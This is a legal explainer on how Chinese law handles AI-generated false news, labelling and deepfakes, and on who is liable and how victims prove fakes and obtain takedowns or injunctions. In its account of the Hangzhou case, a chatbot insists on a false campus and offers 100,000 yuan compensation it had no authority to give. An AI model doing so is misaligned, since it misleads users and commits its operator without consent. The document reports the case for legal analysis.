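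Article 20 comes closest to addressing false news. It provides for prosecuting crimes committed with AI, and lists fraud, insult, defamation, damage to business reputation, misuse of personal information, theft of computer data and obscene material. It does not list spreading false disaster reports, but the list is open-ended and Article 20 creates no new offences, so prosecutors can still charge that crime under Article 291-1.

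Readers could easily overlook the omission. *为创新护航 为安全划界* (People's Daily Online, 2026) illustrates Article 20 with an AI-generated report of a huge fire at an industrial park in Zhejiang, which the authorities had to deny. This example fits Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law much better than any crime Article 20 names.

The Opinions reasonably leave this area out, because they mainly guide judges in disputes between private parties, and a false report of a fire at an unnamed site usually has no claimant.

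### Labels on AI-generated content

China also tries to prevent deception by requiring labels on AI-generated content. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthesized Content have applied since 1 September 2025, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) records. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies.

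The measures require two kinds of label. One is a visible or audible notice that AI produced the content, such as words on the opening frame of a video or a spoken statement in a recording. The other is a hidden label in the file's metadata that marks the content as synthetic and identifies the service that made it. Services that swap faces or clone voices must normally add both.

People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If a platform finds a hidden label, it marks the content as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user has declared the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The measures also forbid people to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels.

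In a civil claim, a missing label does not prove that a video is genuine. The maker may have used software that adds no labels, or someone may have cropped the label out or lost the metadata by recording the screen. Nor does it prove that anyone broke the rules, because a service can supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months.

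The absence of a label also does not make a statement false, since an unlabelled synthetic newsreader can read out accurate news. False statements about a named company are still false when the newsreader is clearly labelled as synthetic.

A missing label can still help a claimant. Posting content without the required label is evidence of fault if the defendant knew it was synthetic, though the claimant must also prove the other elements of the claim. The missing label also makes it more likely that viewers took the fake for real, which supports the argument that the fake lowered the claimant's standing.

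A label marking a clip as AI-generated helps a defendant accused of harming someone's reputation, but how much depends on whether viewers noticed it. Small grey letters on the first frame do little to inform people who see only an excerpt from the middle. A label does not help at all against a claim that the clip infringed someone's portrait rights.

In February 2026 the regulator took action against false information that people had spread without AI labels, according to the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. This was separate from "Clean Net 2026", the police campaign behind the ministry's ten cases. Regulators can have posts removed and accounts closed without a complaint from a victim, so they can act where the Civil Code gives nobody a claim.

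### The objection that these rules suppress true or critical speech

Critics of China's laws on false information argue that officials use them against people who report bad news. In November 2015, when the offence in Article 291-1 took effect, Human Rights Watch warned that the authorities could use it to silence people who shared information about disasters. Early in a disaster, the officials who decide what is false may not know the facts, or may be embarrassed by them.

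The best-known example, which did not involve AI, is that of Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 he warned colleagues in a WeChat group about patients he believed had SARS. Police summoned him on 3 January 2020 and made him sign a reprimand for making untrue statements. The disease was Covid-19, so he had misidentified it but was right about the danger. He died of it that February.

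On 28 January 2020, the Supreme People's Court's social media account published an important criticism, an article by Tang Xinghua on rumours about the outbreak. Tang wrote that the early messages were not entirely made up, and that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed them and started wearing masks. He argued that the law should tolerate broadly true information if the people who share it have no malice and cause no serious harm. In March 2020, after a national investigation, the Wuhan police withdrew Li's reprimand and apologised to his family.

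Officials defend enforcement by pointing to panic and disorder, which the ministry mentioned in most of its ten cases. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court gave another reason in March 2026, according to People's Court Daily. He said that people were increasingly using AI to produce false information and deepfakes, including for insult and defamation, and that the facts in such cases were hard to establish. The wording of the offences also answers part of the objection, because Article 291-1 covers only four kinds of false report and punishes people for spreading one only if they know it is false. The penalties law now punishes people for spreading rumours only if they do so deliberately.

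These limits would protect someone like Li only if the police applied them carefully. An officer who treats any unconfirmed report as a deliberate rumour can detain its author for several days before a judge looks at the case. Article 293 is more worrying because it is not limited to dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents. In September 2013, soon after the court extended it to the internet, police in Gansu province detained a 16-year-old boy who had questioned online how they had handled a man's death. They released him after a public outcry.

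The ministry's AI cases look much easier to defend, since a video of a bridge collapsing is clearly false if the bridge is still standing. But the ministry chose which cases to publish, so they reveal little about how the police handle doubtful ones. They also show how broadly the police interpret disorder. A user surnamed Sun received an administrative penalty for a false, AI-written story that a government department had seized smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan in Lianyungang, though the story seems unlikely to have alarmed anyone.

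Labelling creates a risk for accurate content because it depends on how the content was made, not whether it is true. A factory worker who uses a synthetic voice to report a real safety problem without being recognised must declare the voice as AI-generated. If the worker does not, the regulator has a reason to act against an accurate report. If a platform marks genuine footage as suspected AI, the company in the footage can dismiss it as fake.

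Private reputation claims give critics somewhat better protection, because a judge hears both sides before deciding whether a statement was untrue, and Article 1025 protects reporting and criticism in the public interest. A company can still use such a claim to wear down a critic who has less money. Critics are in a stronger position if they use documents and real recordings rather than an AI reconstruction of the same events, since the company could sue over any invented detail.

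## Who is liable: makers, users, AI services and platforms

Someone who writes a false script for another person's digital replica and posts the result is responsible for both acts. Liability is less obvious when a chatbot accuses a real person of a crime that never happened, or when a company's software produces what a malicious user requests. Article 3 of the Opinions sets the general standard of liability, and Article 7 adds a notice rule for AI service providers.

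An AI system cannot be a defendant. Zhao explains that responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop, provide or use the system, and that they do not escape responsibility merely because a machine produced the content.

### Fault as the default

Article 3 applies fault liability unless a statute imposes a stricter standard. The two stricter standards are presumed fault, which requires the defendant to prove that it was not at fault, and no-fault liability, which makes the defendant liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

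To decide whether a defendant was at fault, and how seriously, judges are to consider:

- the setting in which someone used the AI;
- how autonomously the system works;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
- the potential risks and how many people they could affect;
- what developers and providers did to prevent infringements, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

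A website that clones any voice from a 20-second upload creates an obvious risk of impersonation. The site could easily reduce that risk by asking the speaker to read out a random sentence, which is difficult for someone who has only an old recording. A site without such a check has probably been careless. It is harder to blame the company behind a general chatbot that gets one man's career wrong, because it could not have foreseen that particular mistake.

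An AI system's autonomy affects how fault is divided between the user and the company. Someone who uploads a photograph, writes the script and chooses the final clip controls nearly everything, unlike someone who asks a chatbot an innocent question and has almost no control over the answer. The system's opacity can count for or against the company. A company can argue that it could not predict what its model would produce, but knowing this also gives it more reason to test the model and warn people.

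Article 2 tells judges to distinguish between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones. A company running a closed model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but a developer who has released an open model for download cannot correct the copies on other people's computers.

### Why the court did not choose a stricter standard

According to Zhao, the Supreme People's Court wanted to avoid excessive liability that would discourage innovation in a young industry. Scholars had disagreed about the standard of liability for generative AI, which Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, described to People's Court Daily as highly contested.

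One stricter proposal would make the producer liable for AI output without fault, as with a defective product. The reasoning was that the company earns money from the system and can test it, while the victim has no access to it. Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, rejected the proposal in the same newspaper report. Xiao argued that a conventional product has a fixed form, set functions and a known range of risks, but a model answers open-ended requests and never produces quite the same output twice.

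The unpredictability of AI output is a good reason not to treat every false sentence as a manufacturing defect. It is a weaker reason for making the victim prove carelessness, because it also makes carelessness harder to prove. Product liability might not help the victim of a deepfake much anyway. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products counts software as a product, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a damaged reputation alone.

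Presumed fault would be a middle course in which the company would have to produce its test results and safety records, but would owe nothing if they showed reasonable care. China already uses this standard for personal information under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 3 of the Opinions leaves it in place.

A claimant may face two different rules on who must prove fault in one lawsuit. If a singer says that a company trained a voice model on her recordings without consent, the company must prove that it was not at fault in handling her data. If she also seeks damages because the synthetic voice infringes her voice interests, she must prove fault on that claim.

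A false answer about a named person could arguably fall under Article 69 as well, because the system processes information about that person to produce the answer. A court might resist this argument because it would let many claimants avoid the ordinary fault standard and would leave the notice rule in Article 7 with little effect.

### The first lawsuit over a chatbot's false output

The Hangzhou Internet Court had already chosen fault liability in what the Chinese press called the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. News of the judgment came out in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January.

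On 29 June 2025, the claimant asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When the claimant objected, it replied that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the claimant pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

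The claimant did so, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the app. The court first held that the chatbot's offer of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to make offers or indicated that it would honour them, and the claimant had no reason, based on social custom, to rely on a randomly generated promise.

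The court then classified the chatbot as a service, not a product. The chatbot had no single purpose for which a workable quality standard could be set, and its text was not normally dangerous in the sense required by the Code's rules on hazardous activities. The company also could not sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and the judges thought no-fault liability might hold back the industry.

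To decide whether the company had been careless, the court described three duties:

- The company must strictly screen out harmful content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers can be wrong, with a further warning at the time if an important interest is at stake.
- It must take the measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found that the company was not at fault. The claimant had also offered no evidence of a lost opportunity or extra costs, and the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

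The judgment is less helpful to a company whose chatbot defames someone. The Hangzhou claimant was a user who complained of wasted money and a missed chance, which Chinese law calls purely economic loss. The court said that causing such a loss is unlawful only if the defendant breached a duty of care. Reputation, by contrast, is a right that everyone must respect. A warning that answers may be wrong also does little to protect a person whom the chatbot falsely calls a fraudster, because that person may never have used the chatbot and readers may believe the accusation despite the warning.

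### Stopping an infringement without proving fault

A claimant who only wants the infringement to end does not have to prove fault. Article 995 of the Civil Code lets people demand that others stop infringing their personality rights, and Article 1167 gives a similar claim against conduct that endangers a person or property. Neither article includes a fault requirement, whereas Article 1165 requires fault for ordinary damages.

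The difference makes sense because damages move a loss from the victim to the defendant, which requires a reason for making this defendant bear it, while an order to stop only prevents the defendant from continuing something it had no right to do. Such an order can therefore bind even an innocent buyer of a cloned voice.

The claimant must still prove the infringement itself. Article 995 exempts the demand to stop from limitation periods, while a claim for damages normally expires after three years.

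Article 7 does not remove this claim against AI service providers. So someone who sent a provider an incomplete notice could still ask a court to stop the infringing output, even if the missing information weakened a claim for damages.

### When the system produces the content by itself

The first situation in Article 7 covers content that the system generates automatically. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to recommend a dentist, and it falsely replies that a named dentist in Chengdu lost their licence for selling drugs. The user did nothing to encourage this claim.

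The dentist has to send the provider a notice that includes their real identity and initial evidence of the infringement, which is less than the proof a court would require. A screenshot of the question and full answer, with the date and the name of the service, should be a good start, together with a copy of the valid licence. A dentist who practises under another name would have to reveal their legal name to the company.

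The provider must then promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping its system from generating the accusation. If it does not, it is liable for the harm. Article 7 names reputation and privacy but also covers other personality interests, so someone whose face an image generator keeps producing can use the same procedure.

Article 7 sets no deadline for providers to act. The court's judicial interpretation on personal rights online, first issued in 2014, requires judges to decide whether a provider acted promptly based on the type of service, the accuracy of the notice, and the kind and seriousness of the infringement. By that standard, a provider should act faster on a sexual deepfake than on an outdated job title.

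### When a user deliberately prompts it

In the second situation, a user maliciously induces the system to produce infringing content, for instance by uploading a colleague's photograph and asking for a nude version. The user is liable whether or not anyone sends a notice.

The provider's duty again begins with a notice, but the measures it may have to take now include blocking the relevant prompts as well as stopping generation. If the provider fails to act promptly, the victim can sue both it and the user who requested the picture under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which helps if the user has no money.

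Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court explained the common reasoning to CCTV, the state broadcaster. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. A provider cannot know every prompt in advance or check so much output piece by piece, but it can act once someone points out a particular infringement.

Some users fit neither situation neatly. A fan might ask for a picture of an actress at a birthday party without meaning any harm. The fan prompted the system, so the content is not quite automatic, but the request does not seem "malicious" either. The actress could still sue the fan under the likeness rule in Article 4 if the fan published a recognisable picture. It would be strange if the provider could ignore proper notice from her because the fan meant no harm.

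### How this compares with platforms that host content

Article 7 is modelled on the Civil Code's "safe harbour" for online platforms. People's Court Daily says the notice rule in Article 1195 applies to generative AI "by reference", the phrase the Code also uses to apply the portrait rules to voices.

| Situation | When the company must act | What it must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user posts infringing content on a platform (Civil Code, Article 1195) | After proper notice | Forward the notice to the user and delete, block or unlink the content as needed | Shares liability with the user for the additional harm |
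| A platform knows or should know of a user's infringement (Civil Code, Article 1197) | Without waiting for notice | Take necessary measures | Shares liability with the user |
| An AI system produces infringing content by itself (Opinions, Article 7) | After proper notice | Take necessary measures, such as stopping generation | Is liable for the harm |
| A user maliciously prompts an AI system (Opinions, Article 7) | After proper notice | Take necessary measures, such as stopping generation and blocking prompts | The victim can sue both under Article 1195 |

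Under Article 1196 of the Code, an accused user can send the platform a statement that the content is lawful, with initial evidence and their real identity. The platform forwards the statement to the complainant and must restore the content if the complainant does not sue or complain to the authorities within a reasonable time.

Nobody has an equivalent role when a chatbot produces a statement by itself. A property developer might complain that a chatbot "defames" it by mentioning a building that did collapse. No user posted the statement, so no user has a reason to defend it. The provider's easiest response is to stop its chatbot from discussing the developer at all, which deprives future buyers of accurate information. Article 1195 makes people liable for harm caused by wrongful notices, but the buyers will probably never know that information was withheld.

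Article 7 requires providers to act on content that infringes rights, not on every complaint. A careful provider should therefore check an accusation before blocking it, particularly if the complainant is a company or an official.

### What stopping generation can mean

A platform can delete its copy of a video, but an AI model usually has no stored copy of the false sentence or fake picture it will produce. It generates many different outputs from its numerical settings, and the same prompt can produce a false accusation one day and not the next.

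The simplest measure is a filter that refuses prompts containing the victim's name. Users can get around it with a nickname, a misspelling or an uploaded photograph, and it may also block questions about other people with the same name. A second filter can check the output before the user sees it, but the provider needs a numerical description of the victim's face to recognise it. The victim may therefore have to let the company hold their biometric data to stop it from using their likeness.

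If the accusation came from a web page, the provider can exclude that page from the chatbot's searches. If the model generated the accusation itself, the provider can give it the correct facts before it answers, or train it further not to repeat the claim. Further training can affect unrelated answers because it changes the whole model, and it may not remove the accusation completely.

A few clean tests prove little. If a chatbot makes the accusation in one answer out of 200, 20 test questions have about a 90% chance of missing it. The provider would need around 600 clean answers to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 200. That result would apply only to questions like those in the test.

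A copyright case shows how a court can set a practical standard. Jiang and Wu's *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* discusses a judgment on an AI company's liability for images that infringed copyright in pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company had blocked the character's name, but users could still get his picture with related words. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the company to filter prompts until ordinary requests relating to Ultraman no longer produced images substantially similar to the protected ones.

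A similar standard would suit Article 7, which requires necessary measures rather than a perfect result. Providers should be able to prevent the output in ordinary use, even if a determined user can still find an obscure way to get it. If the victim sends a second notice showing that the same simple question still produces the output, the provider will have trouble arguing that its first measure was enough.

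### Liability before anyone complains

Article 7 does not expressly make notice a condition of a provider's liability. This matters because notice can come too late to help a victim whose employer or family has already seen the fake.

The judicial committee suggested that courts might apply Article 1197 of the Code, which fits the case of a malicious user fairly well. A service that markets itself for undressing people in photographs should know what its users are doing without notice from each victim. It might also be liable under Article 1169 for helping them. Under the 2014 interpretation, courts consider, among other things, whether a platform recommended or edited the content, how obvious the infringement was, and what the platform could have done to prevent it.

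Article 1197 concerns infringements by users, so it fits less well when a chatbot itself invents an accusation. The victim could instead argue under Articles 3 and 1165 that the provider was careless in building or running the system. The Ultraman judgment supports this argument by analogy. The court found the company at fault partly because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its output. 刘 reported that Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court said that, in copyright, liability should match a company's control and its duty of care.

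A company that shapes the infringing content has an even weaker case for waiting for notice. In one case, users of a bookkeeping app turned the public figure He into an "AI companion". The court reasoned that the company's rules and algorithms had organised what users did, so it treated the company as a provider of content and not just of neutral technology.

Children get more protection. *China TMT*, a technology and media update from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that typical cases from the Supreme People's Court require platforms to prevent violations of minors' personality rights as well as deal with them afterwards. A provider whose image generator accepts school photographs and produces sexual pictures could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had notified it.

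The first duty the Hangzhou court set out, to screen out prohibited content, could also make an AI service liable before it receives notice. Cheng Xiao describes it as a duty to achieve a result, so that generating such content is itself enough to show fault. If "prohibited content" included every statement that damages someone's reputation, the notice rule would be almost pointless. It makes more sense to limit the duty to content that is apparently illegal without investigating the facts, such as pornography.

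The dentist in the earlier example would therefore probably get no compensation for harm before the notice if the provider had taken ordinary care. The user who asked the question was not at fault either. Under fault liability, the dentist bears that initial loss, which is the main drawback of the court's decision to protect a developing industry.

### What the 2023 rules require of providers

Providers also have duties to regulators. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, in force since 10 January 2023, cover services that use algorithms to generate or edit text, images, sound and video.

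A provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The provisions do not expressly require the provider to check that the user has done so, and a pop-up with a button marked "I have consent" might satisfy the wording. That would do little to protect a woman whose former boyfriend uploads her photograph, because he would probably click the button without asking her.

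The moderation duties are more demanding. Providers must verify users' real identities, review prompts and results using software or staff, and keep logs. They must act against illegal content and report it to the authorities, run a convenient complaints channel, and publish how long they take to reply. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, also require providers who discover illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report it.

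Zhou's statement that providers cannot check all output in advance is compatible with the duty to review it if review means automatic screening for recognisable problems. For example, software can detect nudity in an image far more easily than it can determine whether a particular dentist has a criminal record.

A breach of these rules is useful evidence of fault, but it does not automatically entitle a victim to damages. A provider with no complaints channel can hardly claim that it took the precautions normal in its industry, and it may also have left victims with no way to send it a notice.

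Merits & Tree reports that platforms have since come under new rules on livestream shopping, which require them to take effective measures against sellers who use AI to impersonate other people. A draft law on preventing cybercrime, which the Ministry of Public Security published on 31 January 2026, would require AI services to detect and block their use to insult or defame people.

The broadcasting regulator has also called for people to review all micro-dramas before release (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*). Platforms that do so will find it harder to argue that they could not have noticed a famous actress in a leading role. Zhao Liying's lawsuit over dramas on Hongguo may test this point.

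### Takedown compared with litigation

Most unlawful fakes never go to court. The news site Rest of World reported in 2026 that ByteDance, which owns Hongguo and Douyin, said it had removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces and voices since early that year. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, the Guangzhou Internet Court had around 700 such cases over three years.

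That is roughly 230 cases a year in one court, compared with tens of thousands of removals by one company in less than a year. These figures can't be used to calculate how often victims sue, because one lawsuit can concern many videos, one person can appear in hundreds of them, and other courts hear these disputes too. ByteDance also counted its own removals and presumably made some mistakes. But the difference is large enough to show that a platform's moderation decisions affect far more people than court judgments do.

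Other removal figures measure different things. Caixin Global's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) reports that platforms such as Douyin removed over 380,000 explicit videos in 2025, but does not say how many were deepfakes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China removed over 8700 illegal items*, the internet regulator announced in November 2025 that it had removed more than 8,700 items and acted against over 11,000 accounts in a campaign against AI impersonation of public figures in livestream selling.

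Takedown is usually faster and cheaper for a victim than a lawsuit, and the victim does not have to find the person who made the fake. However, most of the audience may have already watched it by the time it is removed. The Next Web reports that two influencers accused Hongguo of using their faces in a drama that drew more than 40 million views, and that the platform took it down.

Removal also leaves the maker with the original file, which they can upload elsewhere. It doesn't give the victim compensation, an apology or a finding that the maker broke the law. A victim who wants any of these should save the video and its web address before asking the platform to delete it, because a takedown can remove the easiest evidence to collect.

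## Proving a fake, finding its maker and getting an urgent order

Si Yanli of the Supreme People's Court explained Article 8 of the Opinions with the example of a victim whose face someone has swapped into sexual material to spread a rumour. Suppose a woman learns from a colleague that an account she doesn't know has posted such a clip of her on a video platform, with a caption saying it shows her with her married manager. She wants the clip removed that day, but first she needs a record of it that a court will accept.

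### Preserving the clip

Because a screenshot is easy to fake, she should also save the video itself, its web address, the account's name and number, the caption, the time, the view count and the comments. If the platform allows downloads, the downloaded file is better than a screen recording because it may still contain the hidden AI label.

The traditional way to make such a record convincing is to go to a notary. The notary opens the page on the notary office's computer, records each step, and seals a copy with a certificate. The notary uses the office's computer because someone could set up their own to show an invented page at a genuine address. Under Article 72 of the Civil Procedure Law, a court must accept facts that a notary has certified unless the other side has evidence strong enough to overturn them. But notaries charge fees and keep office hours, and the poster may delete the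 clip before a notary can record it.

Hashing is quicker. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The common SHA-256 function has about 10^77 possible results, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. If the woman registers the hash with a timestamping service on Monday, and the file still gives the same hash at trial, nobody has altered it since Monday. The hash cannot prove that the file came from the platform, or that she did not edit it before registering the hash.

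Evidence services narrow that gap by fetching the page themselves and hashing it at once. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted such evidence in a copyright case, *Huatai Yimei v. Daotong*. The service had captured the web page and its source code, then recorded the hash on two blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers and very hard to change later. The judges checked whether the service was independent of the parties, whether its capture method was reliable and whether the stored data was intact.

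The internet courts then built their own platforms, such as the Beijing court's Tianping Chain. Evidence services register hashes there, and the court's system compares them with the files that parties submit. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation, judges may presume that nobody has changed data since it went onto a blockchain if a technical check confirms the match. If the other side gives good reasons to doubt that the data was genuine before then, the judge must examine where it came from.

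The platform holds other evidence, such as login records. If that evidence may disappear, Article 84 of the Civil Procedure Law allows the woman to ask a court to preserve it before she sues.

### Who must prove that the clip is synthetic

In Chinese civil cases, claimants normally have to prove the facts behind their claims to a "high degree of probability". But the woman may not have to prove that the clip is synthetic, because her portrait claim requires a recognisable image of her that someone published without her consent. The claim would succeed on those facts even if the clip were genuine.

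Her reputation claim does depend on showing that the video is fake, because the accusation in the caption has to be untrue, and it is hard to prove that something never happened. The best evidence is the material the maker started from. If she can find the original pornographic video with the performer's own face, and the room, movements and lighting match frame by frame, there is little left to dispute. The photograph that supplied her face would also help. Without either, she could point to a scar she has that the body in the video lacks, flickering along the edge of the face, or proof that she was elsewhere.

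Detection software is weaker evidence than its error rates suggest. Suppose a program flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If one in ten disputed videos is fake, then among 1,000 of them the program flags 90 fakes and 45 genuine videos, so only two-thirds of the flagged videos are fake. Accuracy may also drop when a platform has compressed the file, which is another reason to get the best available copy.

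The spread of deepfakes also helps people who want to deny genuine recordings. If an employee sues over an abusive voice message from her boss, the boss can say she cloned his voice. She is relying on the recording, so she has to show it is authentic. But a judge should expect more from the boss than a bare denial, particularly if the employee can produce the phone with the message still in its original conversation.

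### Evidence under Articles 17 and 18

Article 17 of the Opinions gives judges a more active role in gathering evidence. According to People's Court Daily, the final text says judges "should" explain to the parties what needs proving and guide them to produce evidence fully and on time. For technical questions, judges should call on lay assessors, forensic experts, experts who assist a party, and technical investigators, who advise the judges.

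This could matter a lot to someone without a lawyer. A judge who thinks a claimant has too little evidence, as some judges did in Wang's case in Shanghai, should now tell her what is missing before ruling against her, although this guidance does not cover the cost of an expert test.

Articles 17 to 19 also deal with evidence produced with the help of AI. Zhao notes that they guide courts on how to evaluate it, and that anyone who fabricates evidence with AI risks a fine, detention or prosecution. According to the Supreme People's Court's release, the articles also cover improper evidence-gathering with AI. Even if the woman is honest, using AI to sharpen a blurred frame may add details that were never in it, so she should submit the untouched frame as well. If a chatbot drafts her application, she must disclose this and check every law and case it cites.

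The Opinions go further in copyright disputes. Once the copyright owner shows that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how its model operates, as 刘 reports. Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court justified this by saying that outsiders cannot obtain such evidence.

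That reasoning applies equally to a cloned voice, although the rule covers only copyright. The Shanghai trial court had already reached a similar result by borrowing from copyright law. A claimant could ask other courts to do the same, and could also rely on the Supreme People's Court's general evidence rules. If a party holds evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, the judge may accept the other side's account of its contents.

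### Finding the person behind an account

The Civil Procedure Law requires a claimant to name a definite defendant, so the woman cannot sue an unknown account holder. The platform probably has more information about the account holder than she does, because Chinese law requires services that let people publish information to verify users' real identities, usually through a mobile number registered in someone's name.

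The Supreme People's Court's 2014 interpretation on personal rights online gives her a way to get those details. She can sue the platform, which will normally respond that a user posted the clip. At her request, the judge may then order the platform to give the court the user's name, contact details and network address. If the platform refuses without good reason, the court can penalise it. Once she knows who the user is, she can add them to the lawsuit as a defendant.

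The procedure is slow for someone who only wants a name, because she has to sue a company that may have done nothing wrong. The judge also has discretion to refuse, which protects people who post anonymously for good reasons. Otherwise, a company could sue a platform just to unmask a critic.

The account holder may not have made the clip. He might have reposted it from a chat group or sold the account months ago. If the file still has its hidden label, the label should identify the AI service and may contain a number for that piece of content, which the service may be able to match to a customer in its logs. The 2014 interpretation was not written for this situation, but the woman could also ask the court to collect the logs under Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Law, which applies when parties cannot obtain evidence themselves.

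A victim who investigates on her own risks infringing the suspect's privacy. Article 5 of the Opinions treats it as an infringement of privacy to use AI to trace and analyse a person's phone numbers, accounts and social media posts in order to pry into their private life and obtain private information. It also covers publishing what the search finds. If she only wants a name for a court claim, her purpose is different from prying, but the suspect could sue her if she posts his home address online.

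### When the maker or the tool is abroad

A man in Chengdu who uses a foreign website to make the clip is as liable as one who uses a Chinese app, but the evidence against him may be harder to get. The foreign site may have no record of his identity and no reason to respond to a Chinese court. If he runs an open model on his own computer, no company has logs, so proof would have to come from his devices, his messages or the account that first posted the clip.

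If the maker lives abroad, the woman can generally still sue in China, because the rules on online infringements treat the victim's home as one of the places where the harm occurs. Under Article 46 of China's 2010 law on foreign-related civil relations, the law of the place where she habitually lives governs her claim. But serving court papers abroad can take months, and a foreign court might not enforce the judgment.

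An order against the Chinese platforms showing the clip may help her more, because it works wherever the maker is. If the clip is only on a foreign platform with no business in China, a Chinese order has little practical force, and she would have to use that platform's complaints procedure or the law where it is based. Chinese regulators can have foreign AI services blocked within China if they break the 2023 generative AI rules, but blocking does not affect copies that her relatives or employer can see from abroad.

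### The personality-rights injunction

Article 997 of the Civil Code lets people ask a court, before a full trial, to order someone to stop infringing their personality rights. The applicant needs evidence that the other person is unlawfully infringing those rights or is about to, and that the harm would be hard to repair if the infringement isn't stopped promptly.

The Supreme People's Court was promoting these orders before the Opinions. In September 2025 its vice-president, He Xiaorong, said the court planned to step up their use against online abuse and false accusations (MLex, *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights*, 2025). Article 8 of the Opinions applies Article 997 to AI. According to 刘, the court's reasons are that AI infringements are cheap, spread quickly and widely, and are hard to undo, so a lawsuit after the event often comes too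 late.

In Si's example, the victim has evidence of the face-swapped sexual rumour and would suffer harm that is hard to repair unless someone stopped the rumour promptly. If the court agrees, it can order the user to stop and order online platforms and AI service providers to take necessary measures promptly.

The reference to platforms and AI providers is the most useful part of Article 8. Article 997 only lets a court order "the actor" to stop, and a platform could argue that the actor is the person who posted the clip. That person may be anonymous, abroad or unwilling to obey, while the platform can delete the clip in minutes. An AI provider can stop its system from generating more clips of the same woman. She can seek an injunction and also send the provider a notice, and it makes sense to send the notice while she prepares her application.

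The harm in her case is easy to explain because money cannot make colleagues forget a sexual video, and more people see it each day it stays online. An actress whose face appears for three seconds in an advertisement would have more trouble justifying an urgent order, because a later payment might make up for most of her loss.

### How much proof, how fast and what follows

Article 997 sets no standard of proof. Few applicants could get an order in time if judges required the same high probability as at trial, but people could easily silence others if judges accepted any plausible story. Chinese law has a middle standard for domestic violence protection orders, which a court may issue if it finds a "relatively large possibility" of violence or a real danger of it. A similar standard would suit sexual deepfakes, but Article 997 does not require judges to adopt it.

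The article also leaves out most of the procedure. One way to fill the gaps is to borrow from the rules on preservation orders, which courts have long used to freeze assets or stop conduct before a trial. The other is to treat the injunction as a separate remedy.

| | Personality-rights injunction (Civil Code, Article 997) | Preservation order before a lawsuit (Civil Procedure Law, Article 104) |
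|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | A current or imminent infringement of personality rights, and harm that is hard to repair | Urgency, and harm that is hard to repair |
| Time for the court to decide | Not stated | 48 hours |
| Security for the other side's possible losses | Not stated | Required |
| Lawsuit afterwards | Not stated | Within 30 days, or the court lifts the order |

If the court treats the injunction as a separate remedy, it could end the matter without a lawsuit and spare the woman a trial about a pornographic video, but she would have no guarantee of a decision within 48 hours. Under the preservation model, she would get that deadline but would have to provide security and sue within 30 days. An applicant unsure which model the local court follows would be wise to prepare a lawsuit anyway, particularly if she wants compensation.

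A fake can spread widely in 48 hours, but she can shorten the process by giving the judge exact web addresses, proof of identity, the preserved evidence and a draft of the order she wants.

Anyone who disobeys a binding court ruling faces penalties under the Civil Procedure Law. An individual risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and detention for up to 15 days. The court can fine a company between 50,000 and 1 million yuan, and can also fine or detain the managers responsible. In serious cases, refusing to carry out a ruling is a crime, normally with a maximum sentence of three years. A fine of 1 million yuan is small for a large platform, but ignoring a court order would be strong evidence of fault in a later claim for damages.

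### An order from 2013

Chinese courts issued orders of this kind before Article 997 existed. In May 2013 the writer Yang Jiang learned that a Beijing auction house planned a 21 June sale of private letters that she, her late husband Qian Zhongshu and their late daughter had written to a magazine editor in Hong Kong. On 3 June the Beijing No. 2 Intermediate People's Court ordered the auction house not to publish, exhibit or copy the letters in connection with the sale, which the auction house then cancelled.

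The order rested on copyright, although Yang mainly feared the exposure of her family's private life. Article 997 would now let someone in her position rely on privacy directly. The case also suited an injunction unusually well because it was known who had the letters, the sale had a date, and one company could stop it. A face-swapped clip, by contrast, may already be on several platforms before the victim hears of it.

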